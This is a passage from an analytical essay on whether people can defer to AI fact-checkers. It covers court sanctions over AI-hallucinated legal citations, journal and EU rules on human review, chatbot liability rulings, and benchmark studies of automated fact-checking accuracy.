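Liu and colleagues give a more practical reason for withholding authority from AI systems that check AI. Methods such as asking a model repeatedly, or having one model grade another, measure whether the outputs agree. If the training data contain a mistake, every answer may repeat it. The best reply is that a checker can draw on sources beyond its training. Zhou and Lin's judges stopped making unanimous mistakes once they had trusted references, although somebody still had to decide which references to trust.

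### What people lose by deferring

A person can hold a true belief without understanding it. Hardwig gives the example of being told by an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle. He has every reason to believe it, but he doesn't know what a quark is. Someone who learns only that PolitiFact rated Trump's claim about manufacturing jobs false is in a better position than Hardwig, but she still doesn't know that the figure for Obama and Biden depends on the starting date. If a friend quotes a different figure, she can't tell whether it conflicts with the first.

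Software can both judge a claim and explain it. A reader who works through a good explanation may understand the matter as well as if she had done the search, though this uses up some of the time she saved by deferring. For many claims, such as the page number of a quotation, there is also little to understand.

A related argument is based on intellectual autonomy, the ideal that people should make up their own minds. Hardwig traces this ideal to Immanuel Kant's advice to think for oneself. He considers it romantic and argues that people who apply it to everything make their beliefs less rational, though he allows that they can choose a few subjects and become independent in those.

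The case for judging a claim oneself is stronger when other people rely on the result. If peer reviewers reach their own conclusions, their agreement gives everyone else evidence, for the reasons Goldman gives, but if they all defer to the same program, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the program's output. A reviewer may therefore have a duty to judge for herself even when deferring would make her own belief slightly more likely to be true, though someone checking a fact for a pub quiz has no such duty.

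Loss of skill is a concern for the same reason. People who stop checking claims may get worse at it, and the track-record test depends on their skill. Professional fact-checkers supplied the verdicts for the 300 claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used. If fact-checkers came to do little more than confirm what software suggests, their verdicts would gradually take on the software's errors, and the software would score well against them. This is a reason to give some people enough unaided work to maintain their skill, but it doesn't require everyone to check everything.

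### One provider for everyone

Even a reliable checker could do harm if everybody used it, because everybody would then make the same errors. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the difference is error. But if a checker rejects a true claim, every publisher that uses that checker or a similar one could reject the claim too.

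A provider also decides which questions its checker answers and which sources it relies on. Human fact-checking has the same weakness when one company pays for much of it. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* reports that Meta's rules prohibited the organisations it funded from checking political speech, although fact-checking had developed largely to hold politicians to account. According to the editorial, checkers built mostly on data from Europe and North America may also serve other regions badly, and these regions may adopt them sooner because they have less money for human staff.

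Governments can also take over this role. In a commentary that the editorial summarises, Asmolov describes how authoritarian states use fact-checking as propaganda, and how AI systems can end up repeating official narratives. He proposes that such systems present competing interpretations and the assumptions behind them instead of ruling on which is true. That would suit the argument over when to start counting manufacturing jobs, but would be less useful to a customer who wants to know whether a biscuit contains nuts.

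## What courts, professional bodies and legislators require

Lawyers who cite cases in an American federal court have less choice than an ordinary reader about whether to check a claim themselves or defer to software. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it.

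The rule doesn't say what a reasonable inquiry involves. A federal appeals court in New York set a minimum in *Park v. Kim* (2024), where a lawyer had cited a case that ChatGPT invented. The court said that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist and are valid. While reading a cited opinion, a lawyer can also check that the quotations are accurate and that the opinion supports the claim.

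Unlike a magazine editor, a lawyer who signs a court filing cannot rely on a colleague's check. This rule is stricter than anything the argument from accountability could establish. The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that signers must apply their own judgement and may not leave it to a partner or a trusted subordinate. Lawyers call such a duty non-delegable, because it stays with a person even when someone or something else does the work.

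Some courts have added rules of their own. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes an amended state rule requiring filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". On a narrow reading, a database lookup would satisfy this rule. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records a much stricter order from a federal court in Georgia. After a lawyer filed invented and misquoted cases, the court required him to swear, with every later document, that he "has personally checked all citations and quotations".

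### Three rounds of AI review

The most detailed account of a lawyer who relied on software to check his citations is Judge Katherine Polk Failla's opinion of 5 February 2026 in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York trademark case.

In June 2025 the lawyer Steven Feldman filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against his client, a company called Affable. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found that the brief cited at least thirteen cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. He emailed Feldman a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he had given up a research subscription because of its cost and could not verify some citations. He also asked MacMull to check a new draft. MacMull refused and wrote to the judge.

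Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him. His response compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient libraries and quoted an article about an earlier court decision as if the words came from the decision itself. In August, while waiting for a hearing, he submitted another brief that cited another non-existent case. One of the two references he gave for it led to a criminal appeal, and the other to a dispute over the legal definition of a pet shop. The case he meant to cite appeared in earlier papers in the same lawsuit, including his own.

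Feldman testified under oath at the hearing that he hadn't had time to go to a law library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the main commercial databases of American case law. He had found cases through Google instead, and then used AI to review the brief in three rounds. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally ran the brief "through AI to check again". He thought the errors had entered the brief at some point in this process. When Failla asked how a quarter of his cases could be non-existent, he corrected her, saying it was 14 out of 60. He agreed that he had not fully cite-checked the brief himself.

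Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its defence. American law generally binds clients to what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* notes that Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue Feldman for malpractice.

Nobody knows whether automated checkers missed 14 invented cases three times in a row, so Feldman's case is not a reliable test of them. Failla accepted that AI had hallucinated the citations, but she did not believe his explanation that the automated check had introduced them, largely because she found it incoherent. Her opinion doesn't establish what he asked the programs to do, whether they searched a database of real cases, or whether they flagged errors that he ignored. Since a database lookup catches most invented cases, he may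 have used the wrong tools or used them badly.

Affable lost because its lawyer, Feldman, had acted in bad faith, had filed false citations three times despite warnings, and had not been frank about it. Failla imposed the heaviest sanction available for that conduct, not for his use of an automated checker, and wrote that she had no objection to AI as such. She could find bad faith without proof that he knew the cases were fake, because he was aware of a high probability of false citations and avoided finding out.

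Failla wrote that even if she had believed all of Feldman's account, he would have violated Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them. On that reasoning, a lawyer cannot defend a false citation by showing that the checker was a good one. A lawyer who relied on a checker that made no mistakes, without reading the cases, would break the same rule, though the violation would probably go undetected.

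Feldman also had to pay for MacMull's work. National Law Review (2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 Failla awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs, out of $43,086.59 requested. She reduced the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practised alone and had limited ability to pay. Feldman argued that MacMull's work had been unnecessary, but Failla disagreed because courts depend on lawyers to report false citations and MacMull's investigation had saved the court time.

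A smaller case from Louisiana is better evidence of what can go wrong when nobody checks software's final output, because the lawyer's account was simple and he had little reason to invent it. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that the lawyer had written with Claude, an AI chatbot. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

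Courts do recommend some kinds of software. In *Dec v. Mullin* (text on FindLaw), a federal appeals court in Chicago pointed out that checking is easier than ever because lawyers can submit an entire brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis. A service that looks up each citation in a collection of real cases is different from a chatbot asked whether a brief looks right. Even research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer can produce hallucinations, and UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found rates of 17 to 33%. Those tools answer legal questions, so the figures don't show how often a citation checker fails.

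### How far the duty reaches

Several people often share the work on a filing. In March 2026, a federal court in Arizona considered a case in which lawyers had blamed a law clerk for filing an earlier version of a brief. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) reports that, under the ruling, lawyers who file a document must read the cases it cites and review their subordinates' work.

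Out-of-state lawyers often need a local colleague, known as local counsel, to file for them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Local counsel said that he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. He was accountable without being punished, which seems fair to someone with little control over the text. Many of the operators in Elish's accident cases were treated more harshly.

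A violation need not lead to a penalty. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in Brooklyn on 2 October 2026, a lawyer admitted that he had used AI to find cases and filed them without confirming that they were accurate. One of the cases did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains that Judge Margo Brodie found a violation of Rule 11 but imposed no sanction. A magistrate judge had already chosen to warn the lawyer, and Brodie had to decide only whether that choice was clearly wrong. She added that the magistrate judge could well have punished him.

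English law puts more of the burden on the people who run law firms and chambers. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases of false citations together. In one, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on other people's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources. It also called for leadership, training and regulation across the profession, as Lee points out in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*. This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that control depends partly on what people do before a system is in use.

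Training and policies don't guarantee that anyone checks. In April 2026 the large New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a bankruptcy court that an emergency motion contained false citations. According to its letter, which Barago quotes, the firm had comprehensive policies and training requirements for AI, but its lawyers had not followed them. The firm learned of the errors from its opponents.

Opposing lawyers are useful checkers because they want to find mistakes and don't share the author's draft or research notes, but it is less clear whether they have a duty to check. In *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration lawyer had cited two cases and a quotation that did not exist. She denied using AI and thought she had copied the passage from another brief. The judges found her denial plausible and only admonished her. They said the other side's failure to notice the errors "also gives us pause, albeit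 to a lesser degree". Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) concludes that the court imposed no formal duty to audit an opponent's brief.

Having to pay may have more effect than a judge's pause. An Oregon court ordered lawyers to pay just over $8,000 to the opponents who had found and responded to errors in the lawyers' brief. In a California case that Barago describes, a lawyer had to pay $10,000 for fabricated quotations and unsupported citations. That money went to the court because the opposing lawyers seem to have learned of the problem only when the court raised it.

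Judges also sign documents that others have drafted. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Mississippi that cited a non-existent decision, invented passages of legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. The judge called the errors clerical, but in October 2026 an appeals court vacated a later injunction in the case and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. An error in a court order can do more damage than one in a brief because the order takes effect before an opponent can check it.

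### How often courts find false citations

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains the best-known database of these decisions. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was unconfirmed. National counts use their own definitions. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by 28 October, and Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 284 Canadian decisions by 4 November.

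These totals can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI or how many false citations passed unnoticed. The trend is also uncertain. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, and describes the problem as accelerating. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters. Both can be true if the number of cases in the first quarter was exceptionally high.

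Each type of error corresponds to one of the three checks on a cited source. In an analysis of 3,609 errors that Legal Reader summarises, 53% were invented cases, which an existence check would catch. False quotations made up 20%, and misdescriptions of real cases 26%. Misdescriptions are probably undercounted, because they are harder to find.

Most of the people involved have few resources. In 60% of the American cases in the same analysis, people were representing themselves. Stanford CIS examined 114 American cases involving lawyers' filings and found that 90% of the firms were small or solo practices. Such lawyers may have no colleague to check their work and, like Feldman, no subscription to a major database. A duty to read every case is harder for them to meet, although Feldman admitted that he could have used a library.

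Enforcement is usually much milder than the default judgment in Flycatcher. In the Canadian database, 42% of cases ended in a warning and 35% in no recorded sanction. Many of the litigants had no lawyer, and a judge may reasonably be more lenient with them. Even so, the likely penalty gives a lawyer less reason to spend an hour checking than the wording of the rules implies.

### What journals ask of authors

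Scientific journals rely on authors' promises more than on sanctions. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires each author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or critically revise the text, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Accountability here means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the work's accuracy or integrity.

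An author can keep that promise without checking every claim. The ICMJE expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part and to have confidence in the integrity of the others' contributions, so a statistician can sign a paper without examining its tissue samples. Hardwig's 99 physicists could hardly have published their paper under a rule like the one in *Park v. Kim*.

The same recommendations exclude chatbots from authorship because chatbots cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. People remain responsible for any material they produced with AI, and they should review and edit it carefully because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong, incomplete or biased. The ICMJE accepts verification of references against either the original publication or an electronic source such as PubMed, a database of medical literature, though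 a PubMed lookup confirms only that the cited work exists.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors and publishers, also has a statement on AI tools that makes authors fully responsible for a manuscript, including any parts that an AI tool produced. Neither body says that authors must read every work they cite in full, though an author who hasn't read a source will struggle to answer questions about it.

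### Human review under the EU AI Act

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or alter text must disclose that the text is artificially generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

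Suppose a news site uses a language model to write a report on lead in a town's water. If the site labels the report as AI-generated, Article 50(4) doesn't require anyone to check it. The site can leave the label off only if someone reviews the report and the publisher takes editorial responsibility for it, so a careful review alone is not enough.

The article doesn't define how thorough the review must be or mention checking facts. An editor could review the text, in an ordinary sense, by correcting the grammar or by asking for the laboratory report. Green's objection to human oversight of government algorithms applies here too, because a superficial review could remove the warning but leave the errors. Regulators could reduce the risk by asking publishers what their reviewers do and how many errors they catch. The publisher's responsibility also gives it a reason to check, but the strength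 of that reason depends on how much false statements harm it.

### Who pays when nobody checked

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline had to pay for a false statement by its website chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow this.

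Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026) uses the case to show how quickly a tribunal can reject the defence that "the AI did it".

The tribunal found Air Canada negligent, not strictly liable, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have compared one part of the website with another. Air Canada was therefore responsible for checking, but the tribunal didn't require a person to read each answer. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence.

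In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against the developer of ChatGPT. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist doubted this, soon established that it was untrue, and never published it. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors. It also found no proof that OpenAI had been at fault and no damages that Walters could recover.

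The Walters ruling shows that a court may expect a chatbot's user to check its output, which the tribunal did not expect of Moffatt. But the result depended heavily on the fact that the only reader, a journalist, knew that the software made mistakes and checked. If he had printed the accusation, Walters would have had a stronger claim to real harm and might also have sued him. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a warning protects a developer in every case.

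The regional court in Hamburg, Germany, was stricter with a developer in September 2025. xAI's chatbot Grok had stated on X that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. The court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding xAI to spread the claim, and treated the statement as the company's own because it appeared on an account that xAI ran. An injunction does not compensate anyone, but Campact did not have to show that a person at xAI had written or approved the post.

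These rules and rulings demand quite different things before a claim goes out:

| Rule or ruling | What it demands | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 and *Park v. Kim* | The lawyer reads the cited authorities | The lawyer, and sometimes the client |
| *Ayinde* | The lawyer checks AI research against authoritative sources | The lawyer, with further duties for the profession's leaders |
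| ICMJE and COPE | Authors review AI output and can divide the work | The authors |
| Article 50(4) | Human review and editorial responsibility, or a label | Whoever publishes the text |
| *Moffatt* | Reasonable care, by no fixed method | The company that used the chatbot |
| *Walters* | Fault by the developer, and harm, before it must pay | Nobody, on the facts of that case |

Only American litigation clearly follows the position that people must check everything they put their name to, partly because there is less text to check. A lawyer can read the 60 cases in a brief within a few days, and a judge may rely on them to decide someone's rights. An airline cannot have a person read every chatbot reply before the customer sees it, so *Moffatt* comes closer to the position that software may do the checking if someone stays liable. Under a negligence standard, a company can also offer accuracy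 tests as evidence that it took care, whereas a lawyer who has not read the cases gets no credit for choosing a well-tested checker.

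## Tests of automated fact-checkers on public claims

A company that wants to show it took care can cite many tests of a fact-checker's accuracy. Most of these tests use public claims, such as politicians' statements and social-media posts, because people have already judged many of those claims. A high score may mean that the software judges evidence well, but it may also mean that the software found somebody else's verdict or that the people it was compared with were careless.

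### SAFE and the crowd raters

Google DeepMind's SAFE was an early case of software appearing to beat people. Wei, Yang and colleagues described it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE uses a language model to split a long answer into single facts, rewrite each fact to make sense on its own, and drop any that are irrelevant to the question. The model then runs a series of Google searches for each remaining fact, using earlier results to choose later queries, and decides whether the results support the fact.

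The team compared SAFE's verdicts with those of crowdsourced human raters on about 16,000 facts, mostly from the AI-written biographies collected for *FActScore*. The two agreed on 72% of them. The researchers then checked a random 100 of the disagreements themselves and concluded that SAFE was right in 76 cases and the human raters in 19. SAFE also cost less than a tenth as much as the human raters.

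The researchers were judging their own system, and they re-examined only the facts on which SAFE and the raters disagreed. They would have missed any false statement that both accepted, so the test doesn't measure SAFE's overall accuracy. The raters had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so some of the raters' mistakes may reflect missing evidence rather than poor judgement.

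Crowd raters are a weak standard. They usually work alone, for a small payment per task, and without an editor. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) found that their verdicts often match those of experts, but that quality varies with the workers' experience and when they make the judgement. SAFE therefore showed that software could outdo the cheap human checking many organisations would otherwise buy, but not that it could outdo a professional.

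### Newer benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test items with agreed answers. Fact-checking benchmarks often report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A checker with 60% precision and 75% recall has an F1 score of 0.67, and a perfect checker scores 1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

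In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and four smaller Japanese models in October 2026. The claims came from older chatbots' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and one chatbot had wrongly answered that there is normally a fee. Three professional annotators checked each of the 1,913 claims against government, company, news and similar websites, which cost about $7.50 per claim.

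The models had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Their macro-F1 scores depended on how much of the search the researchers had already done for them:

| What the model received with the claim and its date | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.557 | 0.593 |
| Extracts from up to ten web pages | 0.705 | 0.707 |
| A long extract from the right page | 0.716 | 0.726 |
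| The passage the annotators had used | 0.776 | 0.761 |

Random guessing would score about 0.31. Both models made many mistakes even when given the passage that decided the claim. Two further annotators judged 50 of the claims from the same passages, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of them. This suggests that the passages usually gave a careful human reader enough information to judge the claim, although the agreement rate is not an F1 score.

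An overall score can also hide a higher error rate on the claims where mistakes do the most damage. With the long extract, Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 77% of supplementary claims but only 67% of those that directly answered the question. GPT-5.1 showed a smaller gap, which could be due to chance. The four small models began to approve nearly every claim when the researchers also gave them the original question and the chatbot's full answer. One went from labelling 54% of claims "supported" to 93%. A publisher that uses a small, cheap model should therefore find out whether it checks claims in a whole article as well as it checks isolated sentences.

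### When the software finds somebody else's verdict

Automated fact-checkers score lower on political claims, partly because the verdicts are more finely graded. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", and a model that called a "mostly false" claim "false" was marked wrong.

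Standard models given no evidence scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models designed to reason at length before answering did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a source. The models did best when the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which raised GPT-4o's score to 0.90.

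That last score mainly reflects the model's ability to recognise a matching claim and copy its rating, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict and the retrieval system nearly always put the right summary among the first few. GPT-4o with web search could do something similar, and it linked to PolitiFact's own article on 46% of the claims. Software that repeats human verdicts on old falsehoods is useful because politicians often repeat themselves, but somebody has to reach those verdicts first. The test is much weaker evidence of how well software can judge claims that nobody has checked.

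Researchers have tried to close this loophole. Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites from the permitted evidence, and *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark that includes images and video, regularly adds new claims so that the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. A program can also score well without looking for evidence. In *TRUST Agents* (2026), Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues found that older classifiers trained on labelled political statements scored higher than a system that retrieves evidence. Such classifiers can learn which kinds of statement tend to be false without checking whether a particular statement is true.

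Current models also often disagree with one another. Particle.news' *Study Finds Top AI Models Disagree on Two‑Thirds of Real‑World Fact Checks* reports that in 2026 Lenz Research tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro with and without search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on 1,000 user-submitted claims. The five systems all gave the same verdict on only 328. If each claim has one correct verdict, at least one system was wrong on each of the other 672, so the average error rate was at least 13% (672 of 5,000 verdicts). On 343 claims, verdicts were at least two steps apart on a four-step scale.

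Some audits test whether chatbots repeat falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found in its September 2025 report that 10 leading chatbots did so 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% in January 2026 for 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini. That audit used only ten claims, all false, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would have got a perfect score.

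A good result can also go out of date quickly. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked all of NewsGuard's false claims in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. A publisher that relies on last year's test may be using a product that has changed since then.

### Grok, Perplexity and professional fact-checkers

Users of X can tag Grok in a reply to ask whether a post is true. They typically get a public answer in about a minute. No person approves the answer first, whereas Community Notes, X's other correction system, depends on users' ratings. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language requests on X for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

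The researchers measured the bots' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In an early version of the paper, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed directly through xAI's API did better than the bot on X, so a test of a model doesn't necessarily apply to the product people use.

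The September 2026 revision of *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) compared Grok-3's verdicts on 188 posts with those of three hired professionals. The possible verdicts were true, false and uncertain. Grok-3 agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

Grok could be right far more often than the 57.9% of the time it agrees with a professional. Suppose each post has one correct verdict, everyone's errors are independent, and wrong answers are split equally between the two other verdicts. Two professionals who are each right 75% of the time would then agree on about 59% of posts (0.75² + 0.25²/2), and a bot that agreed with them 57.9% of the time would be right about 73% of the time. These assumptions are crude, and an "uncertain" post may have no single correct verdict.

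Grok may still be worse than a professional despite the small gap, because the published agreement rates count all disagreements equally. Two people may disagree over whether a post is "false" or "uncertain", whereas a bot may call a false post true. In the early version of the study, Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated.

### Why agreement between two models counts for less

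Wack and Warren used Perplexity to check Grok's answers to newer requests, from January and February 2026. They drew 200 requests that Grok had answered "true", 200 that it had answered "false" and 200 with a mixed answer. Perplexity's search model, which was not given Grok's answers, then judged whether each post's central claim was accurate. Where it gave a clear verdict, it agreed with 149 of 177 "true" answers (84%) and 142 of 178 "false" ones (80%).

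These percentages are much higher than 57.9%, partly because the comparison was easier. It excluded Grok's mixed answers and the posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve, whereas the comparison with professionals included uncertain verdicts. Counting the unresolved posts as failures to confirm would have lowered the figures to 75% and 71%.

The more serious difficulty is that two models may share errors, as the earlier comparisons of models' wrong answers showed. The two figures together amount to agreement on 291 of 355 posts, or 82%. Two models that were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 82% of true-or-false questions. But so would two models that were each wrong about 30 of 100 posts, if 21 of those errors were the same, because they would both be right about 61 posts and both wrong about 21. An agreement rate of 82% therefore doesn't show whether the models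 are right 90% or 70% of the time. Wack and Warren make the same general point about their own check.

Professional fact-checkers can be wrong too, though they are less likely to make the same mistakes as a language model. They can telephone a witness or ask for a document that is not online. But their agreement with the software is strong evidence only if the software hasn't copied their verdict. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes accurate replies in which Grok cited fact-checking organisations, including the Persian-language Factnameh. In the study by Renault and his co-authors, professionals rated the posts specially for the research, so Grok could not have looked up those ratings.

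### How far professionals agree

An agreement rate of about 60% may seem low for professional fact-checkers. Older comparisons of published fact-checks found widely varying levels of agreement. In *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), Lim found only moderate agreement between PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. They mostly agreed on statements that were plainly true or plainly false, but much less on those in the middle of the scale, such as "half true" and "mostly false". In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), however, Lee, Xiong and colleagues compared PolitiFact with Snopes and found only one conflict among 749 matching claims, after adjusting for small differences between the rating scales.

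The two results are consistent if professionals usually agree on the direction of a claim's error but often disagree on its size. For example, a fact-checker who used a different starting date might have called Trump's claim about manufacturing jobs exaggerated rather than false. The choice of claims also affects the rate. Organisations can choose not to publish checks of statements they cannot settle, while the professionals in the Grok study had to rate the posts the researchers gave them.

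For middling claims, a verdict from software may be no more disputable than one from a person, but neither can be final.

### Where software does worst

Breaking news is hard to check because false reports may spread before reliable ones exist. DeVerna and colleagues did not test new claims separately, but they warn that models may do worse on them. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents problems during the fighting in June 2025. Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* advises against trusting Grok on any single fast-moving story, although Grok's verdicts may be right more often than wrong overall.

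Automated fact-checkers do better once a falsehood has been around for a while. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". By the time of such a test, journalists have often published a correction that the software can find, which they can't have done in the first hour after the falsehood appeared.

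Software that checks images must also work out whether a picture is genuine and whether it shows the event in the caption. ASL19 reports that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material during the 2026 Middle East conflict. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, also found misinformation about AI-generated images and wars in answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. These examples don't show how often the software fails, but an organisation that checks war footage has little reason to rely on scores from text-only benchmarks.

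Some claims are about events that left no written record. If a councillor denies having promised a tenant a new flat in a private conversation, a search program has nothing to retrieve, and a reporter has to ask the people who were there. Evidence is often missing for more ordinary claims too. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29% of the claims in their collection, although they almost always had relevant-looking pages to read. A checker should label such claims as having insufficient evidence, but one that must choose between true and false will guess.

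A program's score on American political claims is also a poor guide to how it will do in Albanian. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that most prompts to Grok were not in English, and it cites research in which language models' accuracy varied between languages. Smaller languages have fewer news sites and official documents online, so a program has less to search, and there are fewer professional fact-checks to reveal its mistakes.

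### Acting on flags without review

Suppose an organisation runs an automated checker on 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. The checker flags 45 of the 50 false claims (90%), but it also flags 95 of the 950 true ones (10%). Only 45 of its 140 flags are right, a precision of 32%.

The checker is right about 900 of the 1,000 claims, so a seller could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate. But a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate, because only 50 of the claims are false. With 19 true claims for every false one, even a small error rate on the true claims produces many false alarms. For at least half of the flags to be right, the checker could wrongly flag no more than 4.7% of the true claims.

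The same two error rates give very different precision in other collections of claims:

| False claims per 1,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| 210 | 268 | 189 | 71% |
| 900 | 820 | 810 | 99% |

The middle row uses the rate that Niwa and colleagues found in chatbot answers, where 21% of the claims that annotators could settle were false. The rate in the last row is close to the rate among claims that professional fact-checkers write about. Wack and Warren cite a count in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles gave a rating of "true" or "mostly true". A checker tested on such a collection can appear to raise almost no false alarms, but when a newspaper runs it on its own carefully edited articles, most of the statements it flags can be true.

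In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, a language model identified 90% of false political headlines but labelled some true ones as false. People who saw a true headline labelled as false were less likely to believe it.

An organisation that deleted every flagged claim would lose 95 true claims to remove 45 false ones. Deletion is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than about twice as much harm as the loss of a true one (95/45 ≈ 2.1). This is probably the case for statements about allergens in food. For political posts, automatic deletion would silence about two accurate speakers for each inaccurate one, which few people would accept. A milder response, such as asking the writer for a source, does much less harm when the flag is wrong.

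The flags are much more useful for deciding what people should read first. Of the 860 claims the checker passes, only 5 (0.6%) are false, compared with 5% of claims before the check. At Niwa and colleagues' price of $7.50 per claim, human review would cost $1,050 for the 140 flagged claims and $7,500 for all 1,000. If reviewers judged every flag correctly, they would remove the 45 false claims and keep the 95 true ones. The 5 missed claims would still be published, and the organisation would have to decide whether finding them was worth another $6,450.

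## Experiments on people who check with software's help

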